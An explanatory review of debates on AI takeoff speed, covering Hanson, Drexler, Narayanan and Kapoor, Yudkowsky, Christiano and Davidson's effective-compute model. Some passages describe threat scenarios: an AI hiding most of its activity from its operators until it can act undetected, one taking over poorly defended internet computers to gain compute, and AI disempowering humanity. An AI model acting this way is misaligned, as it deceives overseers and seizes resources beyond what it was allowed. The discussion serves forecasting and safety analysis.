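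In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also used citations as evidence. If a few breakthroughs drove progress, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations, but he found that academic progress doesn't look lumpy by this measure in any field. However, citations record which work researchers acknowledge, and don't measure how much each advance adds to what a machine can do. In the same conversation, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. The argument about small gains doesn't depend on that date, so a reader can accept it and still expect human-level AI much sooner.

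### Growth modes that are fast but shared

Hanson's longest-running argument draws on all of economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output. For most of history people lived near subsistence, so De Long could infer output from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures and extended the series back two million years, with 54 data points in all. He then described it as a succession of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time.

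He tried two ways of joining the modes. The simpler one adds their outputs together. The one he prefers combines the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new mode, y:

combined output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. The larger a is, the more abrupt the switch between modes. From the data, Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He interprets this to mean that farmers competed with foragers for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

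| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple addition |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years, after an earlier phase of 58 years |

The two figures for industry differ because the industrial transition is unfinished in the preferred model. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but in this model growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

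The economy's doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 with farming and about 144 with industry. If the next mode brought a similar speedup, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would shrink to between nine and sixteen days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year, growing about 67 million times larger.

Hanson's forecast warrants caution because two transitions make a very small sample, and he gets a third only by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The simpler model fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The preferred model does poorly on timing, since it puts the new mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996, before the paper was written. In another version of the abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

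Hanson expects the whole economy to share in such growth because fast-growing parts of an economy usually depend on the rest of it for materials, workers and customers, so they slow down as they become large. On rare occasions a faster process transforms the economy around it, and the whole economy speeds up. This happened with farming and industry. In both cases the first places to change did not take over everything, which Hanson attributes mainly to how easily information leaked. He concedes that the gains were shared less widely in much earlier transitions, since the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other.

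A new growth mode could still leave governments very little time. *Singularity, part 2*, from the future-technology organisation Foresight Institute, quotes Hanson on what would happen if the next transition were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution. Within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, the economy would begin to double annually, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A transition like the one to farming would be even more sudden. *Singularity, part 2* calls this "a bit hard to swallow".

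*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson names AI as the likeliest cause of the next growth mode and thinks that another, even faster one might follow within a year or two. His view therefore fits the case for steady improvement on locality but not on speed. He expects the transition itself to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal AI systems with the wrong goals. That may be enough time for a company testing its own product, but if a legislature took two years to pass a law, the economy would have changed radically before the law took effect.

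### Specialised services instead of one agent

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation, where a few discoveries could account for most progress, from lumpy tasks, where one AI system has to do nearly everything. Hanson's own argument is about innovation, while Drexler's report on "comprehensive AI services" is about tasks. Each service Drexler describes has a limited job. One might interpret a user's request, another suggest ways to meet it, and others build, test and monitor the result. Separate firms could supply these services.

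In this picture, learning to do a task is a separate service from doing it. A company that wanted a better translator would use one set of AI systems to design and train it, and the deployed translator would have no role in improving itself. The researcher Peter McCluskey describes this as taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. AI can still speed up AI development, but the speedup happens across an industry and its tools. Drexler expects that by the time anyone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services and little need for the agent.

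Drexler's argument, like Hanson's, is more about how concentrated AI progress would be than how fast. Services that design, train and test other services could shorten every stage of development, and dividing the work among them does not determine how quickly that would happen.

McCluskey was only mildly persuaded. Under Drexler's approach, people seeking a cure for cancer would use AI to help divide the project into narrower goals, and would check that each was safe. A single agent could skip the checks and might finish hours or months earlier. McCluskey thought this fell slightly short of a strong incentive to use the agent, but it was close enough to unsettle him. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to come first, but he also expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one. He pointed to computer vision and language processing,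 where systems trained as a whole had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts.

Hanson replies with an argument from the economics of the firm. A company makes something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions and is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, it tends to buy. Most economists now think that Marx and the many others who expected giant firms to absorb whole industries underestimated the advantages of staying small. Hanson suspects that people who imagine one unified AI are making the same mistake.

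Shah has been closer to the truth about how developers build AI. They now train one general model and use it for translation, programming and conversation, where Drexler's picture might have suggested a separate system for each. Customers still often use these models as Drexler described, in limited roles and alongside other software. But a few companies supply the general models behind many AI services, so having many services doesn't guarantee many independent developers.

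### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and have continued the argument in a newsletter of the same name. In the newsletter, they describe AI as "transformative but normal technology". They compare it with electricity, which changed manufacturing slowly.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from its application in products and the adoption of those products. Inventors can work quickly, but they need experiments and new ideas. Developers of applications have to make a method reliable under real conditions, which they often can't learn about in a laboratory. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, has to test them on real roads and expand cautiously, because rare situations cause many of the worst accidents. Adoption is limited by how quickly people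 can change their habits, training, contracts and laws. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until the machines and the work were also rearranged. These stages affect one another, since developers learn from customers what to fix and customers wait for products that work.

Unequal progress between industries further slows AI's overall effect on the economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains this with the Baumol effect. Technology has made televisions and food much cheaper, but they can't replace health care or education, which remain hard to make more efficient. Those services therefore take up a growing share of spending and hold back average productivity.

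Suppose a society divides its labour equally between goods and care and always wants the two in the same proportion. If goods come to need only a tenth of the labour, the labour needed for each combined unit falls from 1 to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and total output rises by about 82 per cent. Even if goods needed no labour at all, output could only double unless care also became more productive. The Baumol effect is much weaker if AI can also do work such as care, so it applies best to jobs that require a human body or that people want a person to do.

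AI adoption among American firms appears to be growing fairly steadily. In the US Census Bureau's regular surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, based on an unchanged question. At that pace of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031, although new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start. The share of firms using AI also does not measure how much each one uses it. A bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has handed over most of its programming to AI, so firms could use AI much more while the percentage barely changed.

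Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work, and users have limited attention for new programs. This is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and it appears in the industry where AI is strongest. However, some of the extra code may have gone into better or larger releases, which a count of releases would miss, and some may not have reached users yet.

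### The objection from inside the laboratory

All this evidence concerns the world outside AI companies, but a company can use AI to improve AI before anyone else adopts it. Its researchers can start using a new model the day it works, without waiting for regulators to approve it or customers to retrain, and they can check many of the results by computer. A hospital could take ten years to adopt AI while a laboratory developed several generations of it. Critics conclude that adoption figures are almost useless for judging whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

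Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their case for slow effects doesn't depend on slow invention. Even if AI sped up the discovery of new methods without limit, people would still have to turn those methods into dependable products, and organisations would still have to learn to use them. AI laboratories also depend more on the outside world than the objection implies. They can often learn how a job is really done only where people do it, and customers help pay for the computers that train the next model. Research inside the company may also face diminishing returns as the easier improvements run out.

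Their reply is persuasive about employment and productivity, which can't change much until people put AI to work. It is weaker about money, because investors can pay for computers years before customers pay to use them. It doesn't cover harms that don't depend on adoption, such as break-ins by a hacking model that only its developer or a thief who has copied it can run. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders will have AI too and that institutions can become more resilient, but thousands of organisations would have to install the defenders' improvements, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

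## The case for a discontinuous takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the decisive events to happen inside one project, before customers or regulators are involved. Near the end of his 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed foom, on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he was less definite about the timing. He thought an AI might take anywhere from seconds to years to go from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, but he still expected it to become more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

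### Improving the improver

A company that builds a better AI researcher can put it to work on its own successor, whereas a carmaker that builds a better car doesn't get better engineers. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the income from a bond. Suppose someone owns £1,000 of bonds that pay 10 per cent a year. If she spends the interest, after 20 years she has received £2,000 and still owns £1,000 of bonds. If she uses the interest to buy more bonds, she owns £6,727 of them after the same period.

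People have always used their discoveries to develop better tools and methods, but never to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their basic algorithms of thought. An AI could do all three, so Yudkowsky considers the past growth of the human economy a poor guide to what an AI would achieve.

Yudkowsky expects AI development to be less stable than compound interest, which produces only steady exponential growth. He thinks that when better algorithms, more hardware and a better understanding of AI all feed one another, the process should either die out or run away. Steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he calls the "soft takeoff keyhole". One reader objected that the growth rate in his bond example can take any value, so there is no keyhole. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky admits nobody can calculate the trajectory, and asked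 how he could then rule out a timescale of six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can judge a target to be small without knowing where the arrow will land, and that the timescales on which people can react are a small part of the possible range. The reader answered that people will do the early work and build the parts, so progress will start on a human timescale. That seems right, but it leaves open how long progress would stay on that timescale.

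In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated the instability with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

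The speed of self-improvement depends on how large each improvement is and how soon the AI can use it to make the next. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour compounds to roughly 6,300-fold over a year, far more than a single hundredfold gain that takes the whole year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite its own software and rent or steal existing computers, since waiting for new chip factories would take too long. He takes Hanson to expect, roughly, a world in which k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, stays just above 1 and growth remains manageable. Yudkowsky himself forecasts a k far above 1, with each improvement quickly leading to more.

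Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models of an economy run by copied human minds left out the most important effects. He argued that ten ordinary researchers can't always replace one excellent researcher, and that no number of chimpanzees can. He expected better design to matter more than greater size or speed, and all three to matter more than additional copies. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model didn't mean he thought it negligible.

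### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have similar overall anatomy, though the human brain is about four times as large. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet humans later designed nuclear reactors. Apparently a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once.

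Yudkowsky also infers from the fossil record that returns did not diminish sharply as hominid intelligence improved, since each improvement doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long as the last. Brains also grew, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy, now about 20 per cent of the body's total. If better mental algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains, so the algorithms presumably made additional tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against the view that each step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, and he suggests that a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

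In 2008 Yudkowsky said that comparing humans with chimpanzees only lightly suggests a threshold, because millions of years leave time for many separate changes. Hanson argues that humans dominate mainly because they can accumulate knowledge. If so, that gain may be one that can happen only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely begun to benefit from accumulating knowledge, since AIs could copy complete skills from one to another.

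In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of an online exchange about takeoff, Paul Christiano objected that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should build the equivalent of a clumsy but employable human long before they build anything superhuman. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes much the same objection. Yudkowsky replied that evolution reached humans by adding relatively few genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee, which proves that a small change can have enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. His reply shows that such a leap is possible, but not that developers will make it before they have built many useful intermediate systems.

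### How one project could jump ahead

A single missing component could hold back an otherwise complete AI, as in MTAIR's example of the unfinished brain emulation. Whoever added the last part would get most of the benefit at once. Beforehand, an outsider would see plenty of promising research but few working products, and the paper describing the last part might look much like any other. Yudkowsky concedes that the human brain can't have evolved in quite this way, because all our ancestors needed working brains. AI Impacts objects that large jumps have been rare even though society has invented many simple things. It would reconsider if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

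An AI could also improve gradually until it crosses a threshold of generality or coherence. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected such a threshold when an AI understood the field of AI well enough to rewrite its standard textbook. The AI could then redesign itself from first principles instead of just tuning its code. Before that, it would probably look from the outside like a capable assistant that still needed people for the difficult ideas.

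Some arithmetic shows how coherence could appear suddenly. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. An AI that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish about one project in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of them, and at 99.99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Anyone who tracked only finished 1,000-step projects would see the success rate climb from almost zero to 90 per cent with little warning. But a tester who also tried 100-step projects would have found the first AI finishing 37 per cent of those, and could have anticipated the change. METR's time horizon gives this kind of warning if the tester has access to the model and enough long tasks.

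A threshold in behaviour would be harder to detect. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would probably get caught. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it can act without that risk. Its ability to deceive might have risen smoothly, while its operators saw a well-behaved system that had learned to avoid whatever they disliked.

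An overhang exists when far more computing power is available than a new algorithm needs. It could magnify a modest advance by letting the algorithm run immediately on a huge scale. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI then gains computing power by renting more computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make a moderately efficient AI improve itself only ten times as fast. That would still cut fifty years to five, even before the first improvements sped up the later ones. He also suspects an overhang in speed, because processors perform billions of steps a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times.

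Outsiders can count data centres, but they can't tell how much more the same machines would do with a better algorithm. AI Impacts doubts that developers would leave such an overhang of capacity unused. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already have bought it by the time AI approached human level, so an overhang could appear only after a sudden jump in something else. AI Impacts also argues that although a company can copy a new AI onto millions of machines overnight, the AI normally replaces software that was only slightly worse. A contributor to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replies that people can take a long time to notice a big breakthrough, and that an overhang builds up in the meantime.

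If one project fully automated its research, progress could jump without any new insight, because the last people involved would no longer limit its speed. The first company to reach this stage could reserve the system for its own research, so its public products might reveal little. Its internal records would contain earlier signs, such as how much of each experiment AI carried out and how often people had to intervene.

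Christiano doubts that removing the last people from AI research would cause a jump, because by then they would add little to the output. Whether he is right depends on how much of the research time their work takes up. If an experiment takes 24 hours and a person then spends one hour reviewing it, removing the review shortens the cycle by 4 per cent. If the experiment takes one hour and the review takes 24, removing the review makes research 25 times as fast. A company under competitive pressure would probably cut such a review long before it caused that much delay, unless a law or its own safety rules required it. Christiano does think a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

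### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put these possibilities into one expression:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Suppose a project has 100 researchers and needs 50 researcher-months to raise its AI by one point on some scale. The AI improves by 100/50 = 2 points a month. Once it can do the work of 900 more researchers, the rate rises to 1,000/50 = 20 points a month. If a new algorithm also halves recalcitrance, the rate reaches 40 points a month. If instead the easy improvements have run out and each point takes 500 researcher-months, the rate falls back to 2 points a month despite ten times the effort.

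Bostrom thought optimisation power, the effort and skill applied to improving an AI, would grow quickly once the AI itself was doing most of that work. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, could stay high for years while researchers lacked one key insight and then fall sharply when they found it. In that case an AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

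It is very hard to infer from past progress whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. The steady fall in the price of computing, for example, might suggest that improvement isn't getting harder. But *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* offers another explanation, which is that costs fall as cumulative production rises, and production has grown exponentially. Progress may have sped up simply because people put in more effort. Bostrom's ratio helps show where people disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement until somebody measures recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain.

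### What deep learning changed

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had been wrong about the years from 2015 to 2020, because events had moved even further from Hanson's expectations than he had predicted. Deep learning had generalised earlier and faster than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. His examples included AlphaGo, which had broken the trend in computer Go with little new technology, and the language model GPT-3, which handled a wide range of subjects without separate programming for each. He still considered this generality shallow, because the systems learned enormous numbers of overlapping patterns and didn't yet generalise far beyond their data. He also called it "very plausibly true" that the first AI with general reasoning ability would be weaker than a human.

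These developments counted against Hanson's expectation of many specialised systems, but they also weakened the case for the route to foom that Yudkowsky described in 2008. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected at the time that a working AI would probably have a small, already well-optimised program, and that most of its mind would be a vast set of learned connections too complex for it to redesign. Modern AI systems are much like that. To improve one substantially, a developer usually has to train a new model, which takes large amounts of computing power and often weeks or months. An AI that took over this work could choose better experiments and invent more efficient methods, but it could not rewrite itself within hours.

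Events also happened in a different order from the 2013 scenario, in which an AI first improved itself as far as existing hardware allowed and only then learned to predict protein structures. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that did not improve itself, predicted many structures well enough to begin replacing other methods. Since then, companies have sold broadly useful AI systems for years without a foom, which fits Christiano's expectation of useful intermediate systems better than Yudkowsky's original picture.

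In 2021 Yudkowsky still expected world output to grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. But he no longer took much comfort in a slower takeoff, and answered several of Christiano's milder scenarios by saying that everyone would still die. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because its makers could not reliably give it the goals they intended. Their argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, but not on this happening within weeks or in only one project. MIRI now calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

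### Whether anyone would see a threshold coming

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, began its collection of arguments for a jump because she thought the debate had changed few minds. The organisation found none of the arguments convincing enough to make a large jump more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are rare. It regards the intelligence explosion as the familiar case of a positive feedback loop, and notes that very few such loops move fast and far enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but considered that less likely.

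AI Impacts also explains why competition should keep value for money from jumping when a technology crosses a valuable threshold. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as a slower one. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 metres a second will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, so value for money will not jump even if bullet speed does. Christiano applies similar reasoning to AI. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else should have found it worthwhile six months earlier to spend half as much on an AI that would transform the world but not take it over.

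Both arguments assume that investors know roughly where the threshold is, but Yudkowsky thinks they seldom do. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answers that surprises like AlphaGo come from fields where little money has been spent, and that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, its developers will have invested trillions of dollars. That investment should remove many cheap opportunities, but it can't ensure that developers understand the systems they are paying for.

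A feedback loop can also look almost the same just below and just above its threshold. A signal that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 each round falls to 0.90 after 100 rounds, while one multiplied by 1.001 rises to 1.11. After 10,000 rounds, the first has practically vanished and the second has reached about 22,000. Someone watching only the early output could easily mistake the difference for noise. Fermi knew in advance from the physics of neutrons that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

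Thresholds are hard to see in advance, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that AI has one. The comparison with Fermi's reactor is also less alarming than it seems, because just above the threshold the reaction grew slowly enough for him to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut it down. A jump would require AI to pass quickly through the range in which self-improvement is real but modest. Yudkowsky thinks this range could be narrow. Christiano expects AI's impact to take around a year to double when its contribution to research overtakes that of humans, with later doublings coming faster. Even so, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

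## The case for an intermediate transition

Christiano gave most of the remaining probability to a transition he had described in 2018. He argued that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and that the weaker system will already have changed the world a great deal by then. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years, not months or decades.

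### Weaker versions come first

Christiano argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as much effect as AGI itself. If both are true, people will build and use the worse version first, and no single step will bring most of the change. He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He wrote that he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

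Christiano used the same reasoning against several arguments for a discontinuous takeoff. An AGI could improve itself, but a worse AI would already have been improving itself more slowly. A company could get a sudden gain by scaling up a trained model, but someone would have scaled up a worse model first. An AGI might be much quicker to deploy than earlier software, but a slightly worse one would be almost as quick. These replies are strongest when an ability comes in degrees, and weaker against Yudkowsky's worry about a missing component. Christiano's main response to that worry was to ask why anyone should expect such a component.

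Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, while world output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year. His "slow" takeoff therefore includes several years in which the economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, and then a year in which it doubles. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down it.

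Christiano thought he and his opponents disagreed mainly about the years before superintelligence. He expected people to make the crucial decisions in a world already in upheaval, while his opponents imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also said that AI would affect the world more and sooner on his view than on theirs, a description Yudkowsky called "disingenuous" in Yudkowsky and Christiano. The word "sooner" is ambiguous, because a slow takeoff brings large effects earlier relative to superintelligence, but those effects could still come later on the calendar.

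*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's output test, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it transforms everything. Suppose AI produces 0.1 per cent of world output and grows tenfold a year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output rises by 4 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies by more than five. The takeoff counts as fast, even though AI has grown at a steady rate, because the first one-year doubling begins soon after the end of the second year, when output is only about a fifth above its starting level. If AI's output had tripled each year instead, the four-year doubling would have finished about two months before the one-year doubling began, and the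 takeoff would have counted as slow.

Kokotajlo has raised a more worrying objection to the test, that people could lose control of AI before economic growth speeds up at all. Measuring what AI can do, rather than what it has already done to the economy, would avoid both problems.

### From 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson proposed such a measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that could be done remotely or that a human brain does, so even a plumber's job includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it.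 Enough computing power must also exist to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks.

At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, which is 20 per cent of the roughly $50 trillion that pays for labour. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5 per cent through one isolated success, such as automated driving, and by 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world.

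The model measures AI progress by growth in "effective compute":

effective compute = software quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

Better software adds to effective compute because it lets a developer get the same result from fewer calculations. One calculation with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Davidson then estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from performing 20 per cent of tasks to performing all of them, and how quickly developers will supply it.

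His best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Biology gives one reason to expect a small gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times larger takes only about ten times as much computing power. The history of automation suggests a larger gap. People may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to building machines that could do the rest. AI could similarly take over a fifth of today's tasks by methods that don't extend to the others.

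Davidson first estimates the speed without any help from AI. Larger budgets and human research initially raise effective compute by about 0.7 factors of ten a year. This falls to about 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, an increase of four factors of ten takes eight years. Accounting more carefully for investment and its bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years. Davidson then lets AI take over a growing share of software research, chip research and the wider economy, which cuts the 12 years to about five.

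Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Davidson also ran the model many times with different values. This lowered the median to about three years. He excluded combinations in which AI was both easy to build and separated from today's systems by an enormous gap, since AI can't be both, and this made the average gap smaller. The median also fell because the runs allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The table gives the results in years, along with Davidson's estimates after he adjusted for what he thought the model had missed.

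| Years from 20 to 100 per cent | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tasks in the general economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Model, tasks in AI software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson, tasks in the general economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson, tasks in AI software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Takeoff looks slower in AI research because the measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work, it may already do much more than a fifth of the work of improving AI. Davidson's personal range is wider than the model's because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, which would shorten the takeoff, and some delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

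The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap. At half a factor of ten a year, a gap of one factor of ten takes two years to cross and a gap of eight takes sixteen. The answer also depends on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's central assumption was that training AGI with the methods of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ calculations, and he put the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at about 25 per cent. If the figure were 10³¹, he would have put the chance at about 40 per cent. If AGI is easier to build, the gap is smaller, and developers reach it while they are still using a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it by spending more.

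This model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because it assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort. It shows that a takeoff can last less than a year without any jump in capability, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a jump will occur. It also leaves out the data and practice environments that AI systems learn from. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to examine influential models of this kind as rigorously as they examine climate models, including by comparing the AI models' predictions with what happens.

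Davidson distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years before organisations had handed over more than 95 per cent of those tasks to AI. He expected workers to resist, and people to hesitate to leave important decisions to machines even with good evidence that this was safe. He thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. In that case, anyone relying on growth figures for warning would get very little.

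### When better software speeds up research

Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, because AGI could multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on whether each improvement in software helps AI find the next one faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. A standard equation from growth economics separates these two effects. With the amount of hardware fixed, let

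dS/dt = k · L^λ · S^(1−β).

Here S is software capability, roughly how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β = 0, a constant research staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the same staff's percentage gains halve each time S doubles.

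While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, a software improvement that doubles the work the chips can do also doubles the research labour, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S, and absorbing the constant of proportion into k, gives

dS/dt = k · S^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, k · S^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. In the table, the first doubling after full automation is assumed to take one month.

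| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as capable. Davidson estimated in 2023 that software was doubling roughly once a year, so in every row of the table, about ten years of software progress happens in less than three. This is true even in the last row, where progress slows with every doubling and there is no intelligence explosion. An intermediate transition therefore needs AI to make research much faster, but does not need r to stay above 1. For a government planning the next few years, the length of the first doubling may matter just as much as whether r is above or below 1, which is the subject of much of the debate.

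Progress can also accelerate more or less sharply at the same r, so two researchers who agree on r could still expect quite different takeoffs. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71.

The equation's most important omission is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A better algorithm can double the number of AI researchers a company can run, but it doesn't double the number of chips. Suppose doubling both labour and experiments doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only a third, which corresponds to λ = 0.4. If β is 0.5, r falls from 2 to 0.8, and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last instead of 29 per cent less time. Better software could ease the problem by making experiments use less computing power, and clever researchers could choose more informative ones. Neither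 would help much if a crucial result appeared only after a month of training at full scale.

The equation also puts no upper limit on capability. If r is above 1, it implies infinite capability after a finite time, which is impossible because any task must need some minimum amount of computation. In the first row of the table, if the software can double only three more times, the explosion ends in about two months and leaves it eight times as capable. If it can double twenty times, the explosion takes just under three and a half months and leaves it about a million times as capable. A very short explosion could therefore produce either a modest or an overwhelming gain, and nobody could predict which by measuring r. The value of β could also rise along the way, as researchers exhaust the easier ideas.

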